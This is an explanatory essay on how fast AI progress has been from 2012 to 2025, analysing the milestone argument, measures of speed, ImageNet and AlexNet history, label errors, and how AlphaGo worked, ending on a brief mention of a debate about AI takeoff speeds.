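# The Speed of AI Progress from Image Classification to Olympiad Mathematics, 2012 to 2025

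## The argument that AI progress has been unusually fast

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that aims to build machines that can do tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as recognising objects, playing games and writing. Researchers have pursued it since the 1950s, with long periods of disappointment. Since 2012, a series of achievements has led many researchers, company executives and forecasters to claim that the field is advancing unusually fast and that much more capable systems will therefore arrive soon. Others accept the achievements but dispute these conclusions.

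Five milestones come up repeatedly in this debate. A milestone here is a dated achievement by an AI system that people cite as a mark of progress.

| Date | System | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | Wins the ImageNet contest in labelling photographs, far ahead of the other entries |
| 2016 | AlphaGo | Beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading players, at the board game Go |
| 2019 | OpenAI Five | Beats the reigning world champions at Dota 2, a video game for teams of five |
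| From 2019 | GPT-2 and its successors | Write coherent text, and later answer exam questions and write software |
| 2025 | Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Reach gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students |

The argument from these milestones has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The milestones came quickly, all of them within thirteen years.
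2. They came sooner than informed people expected.
3. They span different abilities: sight, board games, fast team games, language and mathematics.
4. Therefore people should expect further large gains soon.

The argument draws a conclusion about the future from premises about the past, so it needs something to connect them, usually a cause. If growth in computing power produced the earlier gains, and that growth continues, then more gains should follow. Without a cause, the list is only a set of successes chosen in hindsight, and a less flattering list could include driverless cars and radiology.

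### How the systems learn and how researchers score them

All five milestones relied on neural networks, which are programs that pass numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit connects to units in the next layer, and each connection has an adjustable strength called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that in a network that handles images, the early layers may come to detect edges, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. Programmers do not write these features by hand.

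Training produces a neural network's weights. Developers feed the network an example, compare its output with the right answer, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. Large language models, which are neural networks that learn from text to predict what comes next, repeat this over trillions of pieces of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers.

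Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system acts, a program rewards good outcomes, and the weights shift so that the rewarded actions become more likely. AlphaGo and OpenAI Five learned in large part this way, by playing against copies of themselves. More recently, companies have applied the method to language models. They give a model a mathematics problem with a checkable answer, have it write out its working, and reinforce the working that ends in a correct answer. Models trained this way are called reasoning models, and they include the 2025 olympiad systems.

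Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is saturated, and no longer useful for comparing the best systems, when their scores are so near the maximum that it can't tell them apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures how distinguishable the top scores are with a saturation index. The index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the gap's standard error, roughly the size of difference that chance alone would produce. It is near 1 when the leading models' scores are close together and near 0 when they are spread out.

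On a benchmark of 10,000 questions where the best model scores 95%, the index is about 0.91 if the fifth-best model scores 94% and about 0.003 if it scores 85%. The calculation uses the square root of the number of questions so that very large benchmarks do not look artificially precise. By this measure, 29 of the 60 language benchmarks in the study showed saturation, and older ones did so more often. The index measures only how closely the models' scores bunch together, and they can also bunch at a low score, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. The scores may then spread out again with a later generation of models.

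A benchmark is saturated when models score near its maximum. How quickly this happens depends partly on how hard the designers made the benchmark, so saturation within a year or two does not by itself show that progress was rapid. A saturated benchmark also cannot measure further progress. Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, can raise scores without a matching gain in ability.

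### Who makes the argument

Max Roser made an early version of this argument in *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (Our World in Data, 2022). He plotted AI scores against human scores on tests from handwriting recognition to language understanding, setting each field's first AI result at −100 and human performance at zero. Handwriting and speech recognition systems took more than a decade to approach human performance, while systems for some of the later tests exceeded it within a few years.

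Ngo (2023) made the argument more fully in *Visualizing the deep learning revolution*, surveying vision, games, language and science to support three claims. First, AI had advanced so much across these fields that it was becoming difficult to name a task beyond its reach. Second, the advances came mainly from running simple algorithms at larger scale, while theoretical understanding deepened little. Third, most experts failed to foresee the pace, and the minority who foresaw it often also warn that AI could threaten human survival.

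The claim about scale is the one that bears on future progress. If more computing power was the main cause, gains should continue for as long as companies can keep buying much more of it, and should slow when they cannot. A separate difficulty with Ngo's claim about the experts is that a few people will have made bold predictions about almost any technology, so the fact that some of them were right about AI is weak evidence for whatever else they believe. An assessment of their full record would also have to count the predictions they got wrong.

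Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, offered a much shorter version in *Ten years* (2025), an essay for the tenth anniversary of the company's announcement. He wrote that OpenAI now had an AI that outdoes most of the smartest people at the hardest intellectual competitions. He then predicted that within ten more years the company is "almost certain to build superintelligence", which usually means AI far beyond human ability. The essay does not argue for the step from competitions to superintelligence, and Altman runs a company whose investors and customers have reason to like the prediction. It is useful mainly as a clear example of an inference many people draw.

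Benjamin Todd's article for 80,000 Hours, *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (published in March 2025 and updated in October 2026), covers what Altman leaves out. Todd defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system able to do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. 80,000 Hours gives career advice and urges readers to work on reducing risks from AI, so it too has a stake in the subject. Todd describes a pattern in which AI systems go from total incompetence at a task to better-than-human performance within a couple of years. He concludes that it has been "dangerous to bet against deep learning" (the use of neural networks with many layers).

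One of Todd's examples is a 2022 prediction by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so a model trained on text would never learn this. Within months, by Todd's account, GPT-3.5 answered the question correctly with some consistency, and GPT-4 answered it easily. The prediction was strikingly wrong, but Todd chose it for that reason, and only forecasts collected in advance can show how typical it was.

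Todd's main contribution is the causal premise that progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms. He attributes the recent gains to four drivers: larger training runs on text, reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason, more computing time for each question, and software that lets a model use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. He expects all four to continue until at least 2028, but thinks shortages of chip factories, electricity and researchers will begin to limit progress around 2030. He concludes that either AI becomes able to sustain its own progress by about then, or progress slows markedly. He puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%.

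Academic researchers Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) make a more guarded version of the argument in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. They set aside much of the evidence that companies publish about their own products and give most weight to results that outsiders graded or audited. They still find that where AI overtook human experts, it repeatedly went from well below expert level to expert level or above in one to two years. They limit this finding to bounded tasks with clear specifications and checkable answers, and report that people keep a decisive advantage in long projects, unfamiliar problems and physical work. Their evidence supports the claim that the milestones span different abilities, but across a narrower range than the list alone suggests.

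### Five meanings of "fast"

Much of the disagreement about the pace of AI progress comes from different senses of the word "fast". Someone may show that progress was fast in one sense and then draw a conclusion that depends on another. For example, an unexpectedly early olympiad medal shows that forecasters were wrong, but it doesn't show whether anyone's job has changed.

An invented example shows how these senses of "fast" differ. Suppose researchers score programs from 0 to 100 on translating legal contracts. A human beginner scores 40 and the best human scores 90. The best program scored 40 in 2000, and the top score then rose by one point a year to 60 in 2020. That year, specialists' median estimate was that a program would score 90 in 2040. In 2022 a new program scores 90. Its developers used a million times as much training compute as was used for the 2020 program, whereas training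 compute had grown only a hundredfold between 2000 and 2020. In 2024 translation agencies employ as many people as before.

This result came 18 years earlier than specialists had predicted, which is very fast by that measure. But the figure depends on the forecasters as much as on the technology. If they had predicted 2030, the same program would have been only eight years early.

The result also came faster than the field's earlier trend would have predicted. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, calls a jump above the earlier trend a discontinuity. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a discontinuity by calculating how many years the old trend would have needed to produce the gain, then subtracting the years that actually passed. The 30-point gain would have taken 30 years at the earlier rate but took two, so the discontinuity is 28 years.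 AI Impacts counts ten years as substantial and a hundred as large.

Very large jumps are rare in the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, lists ten clear jumps equivalent to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, even though the researchers looked for technologies likely to show them. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts the 2007 jump in computer chess at a little over five years. These figures depend on judgements about what to measure and which past period to use for the trend.

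The invented program looks slower when measured by the time it took to cross the human range, the span of performance between a beginner and the best human, which was 22 years, from 2000 to 2022. Real cases vary widely. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the crossing in chess at about 49 years. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) estimates more than 30 years for Go, so AlphaGo's victory came after decades of progress within the human range. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) gives only three years for photograph labelling, though it bases the beginner's level on five volunteers and the expert's on one trained annotator. Roser cautions in a note to his Our World in Data article that the apparent speed depends partly on when researchers began comparing machines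 with people, and that progress in language understanding would look much slower if they had started testing it earlier.

Measured against computing power, the translation programs' progress slowed to half its former rate in 2022, the year of the breakthrough. Between 2000 and 2020 they gained 20 points while compute grew a hundredfold, or 10 points for each tenfold increase. The 2022 program gained 30 points from a millionfold increase, or 5 points for each tenfold increase. Real increases in compute have been of a similar order. By Roser's figures, PaLM, a Google language model of 2022, took more than five million times the training compute of AlexNet. Costs have risen less than compute because chips become cheaper, but they have still risen steeply. Roser cites an estimate of $9 million to $23 million for training PaLM, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing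 a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. But researchers keep improving algorithmic efficiency, so a fixed level of performance needs less training compute each year.

Finally, the invented program had no effect on ordinary work, while the evidence on real AI is mixed. Drawing on research published before December 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. In the same OpenAI essay where he predicts superintelligence, Altman writes that daily life does not feel very different from a decade ago.

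In his 80,000 Hours article, Todd gives two reasons for the lag. The first is that long tasks require high reliability. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a twenty-step task only about one time in ten, while at 99% per step it succeeds about eight times in ten. Modest gains in accuracy may therefore not help an employer for years and then help a great deal. The second reason is that jobs mix different kinds of work. If coding takes up half of a software engineer's time, making coding ten times faster only about doubles total output, because meetings and planning take as long as before.

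Adoption has moved much faster than employment. Margondai and colleagues cite a national survey in which 39.4% of American adults under 65 reported using generative AI, which produces text or images, within two years of ChatGPT's release. That is nearly double the rate for the personal computer three years after its introduction. According to Todd's figures, spending on the leading AI systems has more than tripled every year since 2022, which suggests that firms find them at least somewhat useful.

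## Image classification on ImageNet, 2010 to 2017

AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, an annual contest in which programs name the objects in photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers built the contest. They chose 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million photographs, and paid online workers to check that each photograph matched its label. From 2012, every team received the same 1.28 million labelled photographs for training and a validation set of 50,000 more for checking its progress. The organisers scored the programs on 100,000 test photographs whose labels they kept hidden.

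Each photograph had only one label, even if it showed several objects. If a picture of a strawberry beside an apple was labelled "strawberry", a program that answered "apple" would be marked wrong. The organisers therefore let each program guess five categories per photograph. Top-5 error is the percentage of photographs for which none of the five guesses matches the label, while top-1 error counts only the first guess. The task was still hard because the categories included 120 breeds of dog.

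### How AlexNet worked

For the winning entries in 2010 and 2011, researchers wrote formulas that summarised small patches of a photograph, for example by the direction of the edges in them, and then trained a fairly simple program to sort these summaries, or features, into categories. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, a network with 500,000 units and 60 million adjustable weights that learned its own features from the raw pixels.

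A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers for the red, green and blue in each pixel. The first layer is a convolutional layer, which slides small blocks of weights called filters across the grid. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the results. A filter whose weights match a vertical edge produces a large number wherever the photograph has one. Because the layer uses the same filter at every position, the network needs far fewer weights and can detect a dog's ear anywhere in the picture.

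AlexNet has five convolutional layers, each working on the output of the one before. After some of them, a step called max-pooling keeps only the largest number in each small neighbourhood, so an object's exact position matters less. The last layers combine information from the whole photograph and give a probability for each of the 1,000 categories.

After each sum, most of the network's units, called rectified linear units, apply the function f(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Earlier networks often used S-shaped functions, which flatten when the input is large. On the flat part, changing a weight barely changes the output, so there is little information about which way to adjust it during training. The function max(0, x) does not flatten for positive inputs, and in a test on a smaller network it made learning several times faster.

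A network with 60 million weights can memorise its training photographs without learning to recognise new ones. Krizhevsky and colleagues used two main remedies:

- **Data augmentation.** They trained the network on random crops and mirror images of each photograph, with slight changes of colour. A mirrored cat is still a cat, so this supplied many more examples without any new labelling.
- **Dropout.** At each training step they switched off a random half of the units in two of the last layers. A unit could then contribute only if its output was useful in many different combinations, which made memorising harder.

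They trained the network on two graphics processors, video-game chips that can do many multiplications at once. The network was too large for one processor's memory, so they put half of it on each, and the halves exchanged results only at certain layers. Training took five to six days.

Convolutional networks existed before 2012, and AI Impacts mentions LeNet, from 1998, as pioneering work in image classification. Russakovsky and colleagues attribute the 2012 breakthrough to a very large set of labelled photographs combined with efficient programming and graphics processors. Their explanation supports the view that scale was a main cause of progress, although later networks matched AlexNet's accuracy with much less computation.

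### Was 2012 the largest improvement?

In the table below, the winning error rates up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues. Those for 2015 and 2017 come from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which lists no winner for 2016, so the last row covers two years.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall in percentage points | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | | |
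| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 3.1 | 47% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 1.3 over two years | 37% over two years (about 21% a year) |

Many accounts give AlexNet's error as 15.3% rather than 16.4%. Both figures are correct, but they belong to different entries. The 16.4% entry used only the contest's training photographs, while the 15.3% entry also used photographs from the wider ImageNet collection. The other winners in the table up to 2014 used only the contest's data, so 16.4% is the fairer comparison.

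The error rate fell by the most percentage points in 2012, but it fell by a larger proportion in 2014 and 2015. The proportional fall is more informative when few errors remain. Using the 15.3% figure raises the 2012 fall to 41%, which is still smaller than either later fall. The error rate had fallen by only 9% in 2011, so 2012 began a run of large improvements.

AlexNet's lead over its rivals in 2012 was more unusual than the fall in the winning error. The runner-up had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner, so without AlexNet the winning error would not have fallen. The other entrants may have failed to improve on 2011 partly because the contest had become harder. The organisers had replaced 90 categories with dog breeds, and the error of XRCE, the 2011 winner, rose to 27.1%. The categories stayed the same after 2012, so the later falls can be compared more reliably.

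Other teams quickly copied the method. Russakovsky and colleagues report that 24 teams took part in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined, and that the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. Nine of them beat AlexNet's 16.4% error rate.

In *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* (2020), AI Impacts asks whether the 2012 result was a discontinuity. Between 2010 and 2011 the winning error fell by 2.4 points. At that rate AlexNet's 9.4-point gain would have taken about four years. It took one, a discontinuity of about three years. Because cutting the error from 50% to 49% is surely easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%, AI Impacts also used two scales that give more weight to gains at low error rates. The discontinuity was four years on a logarithmic scale and six on a scale of one divided by the error. All three figures are below the ten years that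 AI Impacts counts as substantial.

The earlier trend is based on two winning scores, and the organisers changed 321 of the 1,000 categories between the two competitions. Small changes in those scores would also change the result a lot. If the 2011 winner's error had been one percentage point higher, the first calculation would give more than six years, and if one point lower, about a year and a half. The analysis is reasonable evidence against a jump of several decades, but we can't conclude much else from it. The run of results after 2012 is better evidence that something had changed.

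### Were the programs better than people?

In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error of 4.94%, which it described as the first published result to surpass humans on the ImageNet challenge. The human error used for comparison was 5.1% and came from one person. ResNet, which won the challenge later that year, reached 3.57%.

That person was Andrej Karpathy, a co-author of the organisers' review. The review does not name its annotators, but Karpathy's blog post *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* gives the same score on the same number of photographs. According to the review, he practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, using a page that showed 13 example pictures for each of the 1,000 categories. At roughly one photograph a minute, the test photographs would have taken about 25 hours. In 2014, GoogLeNet's error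 on the same photographs was 6.8%, still higher than Karpathy's.

A second annotator practised on only 100 photographs, labelled 258, and got 12.0% wrong. Nearly half of the errors came from not noticing that the right category was on the list. If this annotator had been the human benchmark, people would have said that computers matched human accuracy in 2013.

The 4.94% result was effectively tied with Karpathy's 5.1%. His score, based on 1,500 photographs, has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points from sampling, several times the gap between the two results. ResNet's lead is too large to attribute to sampling error, but the comparison is still with only one person.

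AI Impacts' estimate that systems crossed the human range in three years depends on equally few people. Its five volunteers, without special training, had error rates between 11% and 26%, with a median of 19%. AlexNet beat the median in 2012, at least 14 years after the first successful image classifiers, and ResNet beat Karpathy in 2015. The best volunteer did better than both AlexNet and the 2013 winner, and measured from that volunteer's score, the crossing took about a year, from 2014 to 2015. The exact length is uncertain, but by either measure it is far shorter than in chess or Go.

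Russakovsky and colleagues attributed 37% of Karpathy's errors to confusing similar species or breeds, and another 24% to not realising that a category existed. Much of the difference between a beginner and an expert on this test therefore comes from knowing the list of categories. A network trained on hundreds of labelled examples of every category has an advantage there.

About 21% of GoogLeNet's errors involved objects that were small or thin in the picture, such as an ant on a stem, and 13% involved photographs with colour filters. Karpathy made no errors of the first kind. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* states that its result does not show that machine vision is better than human vision at recognising objects in general.

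Karlsson's blog post *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition* cites a later study that accepted several correct labels for a photograph and separated living things from manufactured objects. He reports that, with these changes, median human accuracy was 99%, compared with 95% for the best model. These figures are second-hand, but they fit the pattern in Karpathy's errors, because the method removes much of the penalty for not knowing a breed.

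### New photographs and corrected labels

Researchers had competed on the same photographs for years, so they might have tuned their programs to the test without making them better at recognising objects. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested existing models on a new set of photographs, collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible, and found that accuracy fell significantly.

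The models ranked almost the same on the new test as on the old one, and each point of improvement on the old test came with more than a point on the new one. If tuning to the old test had produced the gains, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy and the ranking should have changed. The yearly progress in the table was therefore real, though the accuracy levels were partly specific to one set of photographs. This weakens the comparison with Karpathy more than the comparison between one year's winner and the next.

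Some of the fall may also come from bad labels in the new set. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, estimate that at least 436 of its 10,000 photographs are mislabeled. They found that when two very different models gave the same answer for a photograph, that answer differed from the label 11% of the time in the new set, compared with 5% in the original validation set, whose labels the researchers had corrected.

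The original labels also contain mistakes. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected new labels for the validation set, which removed more than half of the mistakes, and found that gains on the old labels had become a weaker guide to gains on the new ones. Some recent models had even begun to agree with the new labels more often than the original labels did, so a higher score on the original labels may mean only that a model has learned the annotators' mistakes.

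Estimates of how many labels are wrong vary widely. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test photographs and found five errors, or 0.3%. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), a review of the relabelling studies, includes an estimate of about 20% for the validation set. Volkov and colleagues, who had trained annotators relabel all 50,000 validation photographs, estimated that about 12% of the labels were wrong. In about 4% of the photographs they found no object from any of the 1,000 categories, and in another 8% the label named the wrong category. They applied a strict standard. In one case they traced a photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah to establish that a snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" was a sidewinder.

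Volkov and colleagues then tested recent models on the corrected labels. They used top-1 scores, which are not comparable with the contest's top-5 errors.

| Model | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, corrected labels | Accuracy on single objects cut out of the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02, trained on ImageNet's labels | 91.3% | 91.4% | 58.0% |
| SigLIP2-g, trained to match pictures with text | 86.7% | 89.0% | 71.4% |
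| GPT-5.4, a general-purpose language model that accepts images | 72.5% | 77.6% | |
| Gemma 4, another such language model | 69.5% | 74.9% | 59.7% |

Correcting the labels barely changes EVA-02's score but raises the language models' scores by about five points. EVA-02 probably gains little because it learned ImageNet's labelling patterns, including the errors. The language models' lower scores don't necessarily mean that they recognise images less well, because they weren't trained specifically to choose among ImageNet's 1,000 overlapping categories. Every model Volkov and colleagues tested scored below 50% on photographs whose original label was wrong, which suggests that many of these photographs are hard to label.

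The last column shows how much a model's accuracy can depend on the rest of the scene. When Volkov and colleagues cut out each object and presented it alone, EVA-02's accuracy fell by more than 33 points. This is a harsh test, because some of the cut-outs are very small and models like EVA-02 train on whole photographs. Benchmark photographs may also be easier than the ones people deal with in practice. AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy: an unseen challenge confounding today's AI* (2024), which describes work on this question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that people still outperformed object-recognition models in real applications, even though the models scored well on existing datasets. It adds that unless researchers account for each photograph's difficulty, they will find it hard to judge objectively how close the models are to human performance.

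Volkov and colleagues also cite a more direct comparison from their earlier work. They asked their trained annotators to look again at difficult photographs for which the answer from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, differed from theirs. In about half of the cases the annotators accepted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own, and in the rest they kept their original answer.

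## AlphaGo and the game of Go

AlphaGo used convolutional networks, which had transformed image classification, to play the board game Go. Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory that built AlphaGo, treated a Go position much like a small picture, with 19 by 19 points in place of pixels. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on those points. They try to surround territory, and they capture each other's stones by surrounding them.

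IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but in 2014 no program could yet beat a leading professional at full-sized Go without a head start. *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) gives two reasons, one of which is that Go has many more possible moves. A chess program works through the possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, for as long as time allows. A chess player has roughly 40 possible moves per turn, while a Go player can have more than 250. Looking four moves ahead therefore means examining about 2.6 million sequences in chess and nearly 4 billion in Go.

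The bigger difficulty is scoring the positions at the end of each sequence. A chess program can get a useful score by adding up values for the pieces and their locations. In Go, a stone's value depends on whether the stones around it will survive, which may not become clear for many moves.

Around 2005, researchers found a way to avoid scoring positions at all. In Monte Carlo tree search, a program finishes the game many times with random moves and counts how often it wins. If it wins 73% of the random games that follow one move and 54% of those that follow another, the first move is probably better. The program repeats four steps:

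1. It follows a path through the moves it has already explored, favouring moves that have done well or that it has rarely tried.
2. From the end of that path, it plays random moves for both sides until the game is over.
3. It adds the win or loss to the record of every position on the path.
4. It adds one new position to the tree of explored moves.

When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most wins, because a move that won 65,000 of 100,000 random games is safer than one that won seven of ten.

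Go programs improved rapidly with this method. In 2009 Fuego, a program from the University of Alberta, beat the top professional Chou Chun-hsun on a small 9-by-9 board. Crazy Stone later beat a leading professional on the full board with a handicap of four extra stones at the start. Schaeffer and colleagues considered this the level of a very strong amateur and reported that progress had slowed over the previous few years.

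### How AlphaGo chooses a move

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), Silver, Huang and colleagues kept the tree search but added two neural networks to guide it. The policy network gives each possible move a probability, so the search can concentrate on a few good candidates. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the search does not have to rely only on playing games out to the end.

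DeepMind trained the networks in three stages:

1. **Human games.** The policy network learned to predict strong players' moves from about 30 million positions played on KGS, an online Go server. It chose the same move as the human player 57% of the time.
2. **Self-play.** A copy of the policy network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves from its winning games more likely. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of games.
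3. **Judging positions.** The improved network played another 30 million games against itself. DeepMind took one position from each and trained the value network to predict the winner. Positions from the same game are nearly identical and share a result, so a network trained on many of them tends to memorise games instead of learning to judge new positions.

During a game, AlphaGo starts each simulation with the move that has the highest score on a formula. In simplified form, the score is

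Q + c × P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, and N is the number of those simulations. P is the probability the policy network gives the move, and c is a constant that sets how much weight P has. The second part of the formula shrinks as N grows, so P matters less as results come in.

When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo takes the value network's estimate and finishes the game once with quick, roughly sensible moves. It averages the two results and uses the average to update Q for every move on the path.

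Suppose it is Black's turn, c is 1, and the policy network gives move A a probability of 0.5, B 0.3 and C 0.05. Before any simulations, each Q is zero, so each move's score equals its probability and the first simulation follows A. The table continues the example with invented results.

| Simulation | Path | Value network | Quick game | Average | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | +0.1 | −1 | −0.45 | A: −0.45 + 0.5/2 = −0.20 |
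| 2 | B | +0.3 | +1 | +0.65 | B: 0.65 + 0.3/2 = 0.80 |
| 3 | B, then a reply by White | −0.1 | −1 | −0.55 | B: 0.05 + 0.3/3 = 0.15 |

In the third simulation, the search found a strong reply by White, which lowered B's average from 0.65 to 0.05. B still has the highest score, so the fourth simulation follows it too. If B's results get any worse, the search will try C, which the policy network rated unlikely. After many thousands of simulations, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

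Even without any search, AlphaGo's networks played about as well as the best earlier programs, which simulated thousands of games for each move. But AlphaGo did not learn the game entirely by itself. *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, which Brundage wrote just before the match with Lee Sedol, pointed out that the program's search used some hand-designed features. The developers' extensive knowledge of Go also shaped their choice of methods.

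### The matches and AlphaGo Zero

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the three-time European champion, five games to none. Brundage notes that Fan won two of five informal games with less time for each move. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a far stronger player, four games to one. Lee won the fourth game after playing an unexpected move that AlphaGo answered badly. In May 2017 a newer version beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player.

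DeepMind then trained AlphaGo Zero without human games. The program started with the rules of Go and a single network, with random weights, that both proposed moves and evaluated positions. It played against itself, searching before every move. After each game, training adjusted the network to predict the winner and to give high probabilities to the moves that the search had ranked highest. The search usually found better moves than the network did alone, so the network improved by copying it, and the improved network made the next search stronger.

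*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level within a couple of days and about five million games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. In a commentary quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), the computer scientist Satinder Singh concluded that reinforcement learning systems can do much better than those that rely on human expertise.

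DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, used a similar method to play chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the best chess programs until then were so specialised that adapting them to other problems took significant human effort.

These results are stronger evidence of general progress than the match with Lee, partly because Brundage had said in advance what would count as such evidence. He wrote that people should think more highly of these methods if self-play alone proved sufficient, or if the same kind of networks reached superhuman level in other games. Both happened within two years. But all three games have exact rules, a clear winner and no hidden information, so a computer can generate as many practice games as it needs. Few tasks outside games have these advantages.

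### Did AlphaGo arrive a decade early?

Silver and colleagues described a win over a professional as "previously thought to be at least a decade away". The source usually cited for this estimate is Rémi Coulom, who designed the Go program Crazy Stone and named Monte Carlo tree search. In 2014 he told *Wired* that it might take about ten years. AlphaGo did it eight or nine years sooner than he guessed.

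Coulom knew the subject as well as anyone, but his was only one estimate. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of experts on Go, but he found that other people had expected a much shorter wait. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in Go programs' strength and predicted superhuman play in four years. In early 2015, Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, told Brundage that it would take five years at most. Other estimates were much longer. In *Notch one more for computers*, Wei recalls a 1997 *New York Times* article that suggested a hundred years or more.

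| Forecast | Made in | Superhuman Go expected |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* article | 1997 | About 2097 or later |
| Yamashita | 2011 | 2015 |
| Coulom | 2014 | About 2024 |
| Bowling | 2015 | By 2020 |

Yamashita came within about a year of the right date, but he was partly lucky. Progress slowed after 2011, and Brundage thinks a forecaster who repeated the calculation a year before AlphaGo would probably have chosen a later date. Bowling's answer became public only after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, and people are more likely to repeat forecasts that turned out well. Even so, "a decade early" describes Coulom's guess better than it describes what experts generally believed.

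Such a forecast also depends on how much effort people put in. According to Brundage, experts on game-playing AI who met about a year before AlphaGo's win generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. Coulom may have been roughly right about how long small teams would have needed.

### AlphaGo and the earlier trend

The first Go program dates from 1968. Grace puts the time programs took to cross the range of human skill at more than thirty years, counting from 1987, when they were already better than human beginners, to 2017. The starting date is uncertain because early programs rarely played in human tournaments and so had no ratings. Whatever the starting date, AlphaGo's jump covered only the last part of the range.

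Brundage roughly estimates that AlphaGo was perhaps "a few years ahead of schedule". AI Impacts, whose researchers put AlexNet's discontinuity at three to six years, has no comparable figure for AlphaGo because its investigation of discontinuous progress does not include a completed case study of Go. Programs had started to improve quickly again in the months before DeepMind announced its result. Strong amateur Go players are ranked in dan, from 1 to about 7. Facebook's darkfmcts3, the work of one or two researchers, gained two or three dan in a few months and reached 5 dan. An experimental version of another program, Zen, briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. Both gains appear to have come from adding neural networks.

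AlphaGo also had far more computing power than its rivals. DeepMind measured its strength on different hardware using Elo ratings, which convert the difference between two players' ratings into an expected share of wins:

expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

Brundage interprets DeepMind's results as showing that extra hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2200 to well over 3000, or from amateur to professional strength. A player rated 800 points higher should win about 99% of games. The weakest version, which ran on 48 CPUs and one GPU, was only slightly better than the Go programs Crazy Stone and Zen. The largest used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs.

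Hardware therefore explains much of AlphaGo's lead over earlier programs in 2015, though nobody tested those programs on equal hardware to measure how much. It explains less of the later improvement. AlphaGo Zero won its 100 games on one machine with four of Google's specialised AI chips, while the version it beat used 48. That improvement came from better training and design, although AlphaGo Zero's millions of practice games also took a great deal of computing power.

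### Sudden progress or sudden investment?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two AI safety researchers, disagree about whether AlphaGo is a warning of sudden jumps in more powerful AI. Scott Alexander summarises their wider debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Christiano expects AI to transform the economy gradually enough that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Yudkowsky thinks the most important change could come with very little warning.

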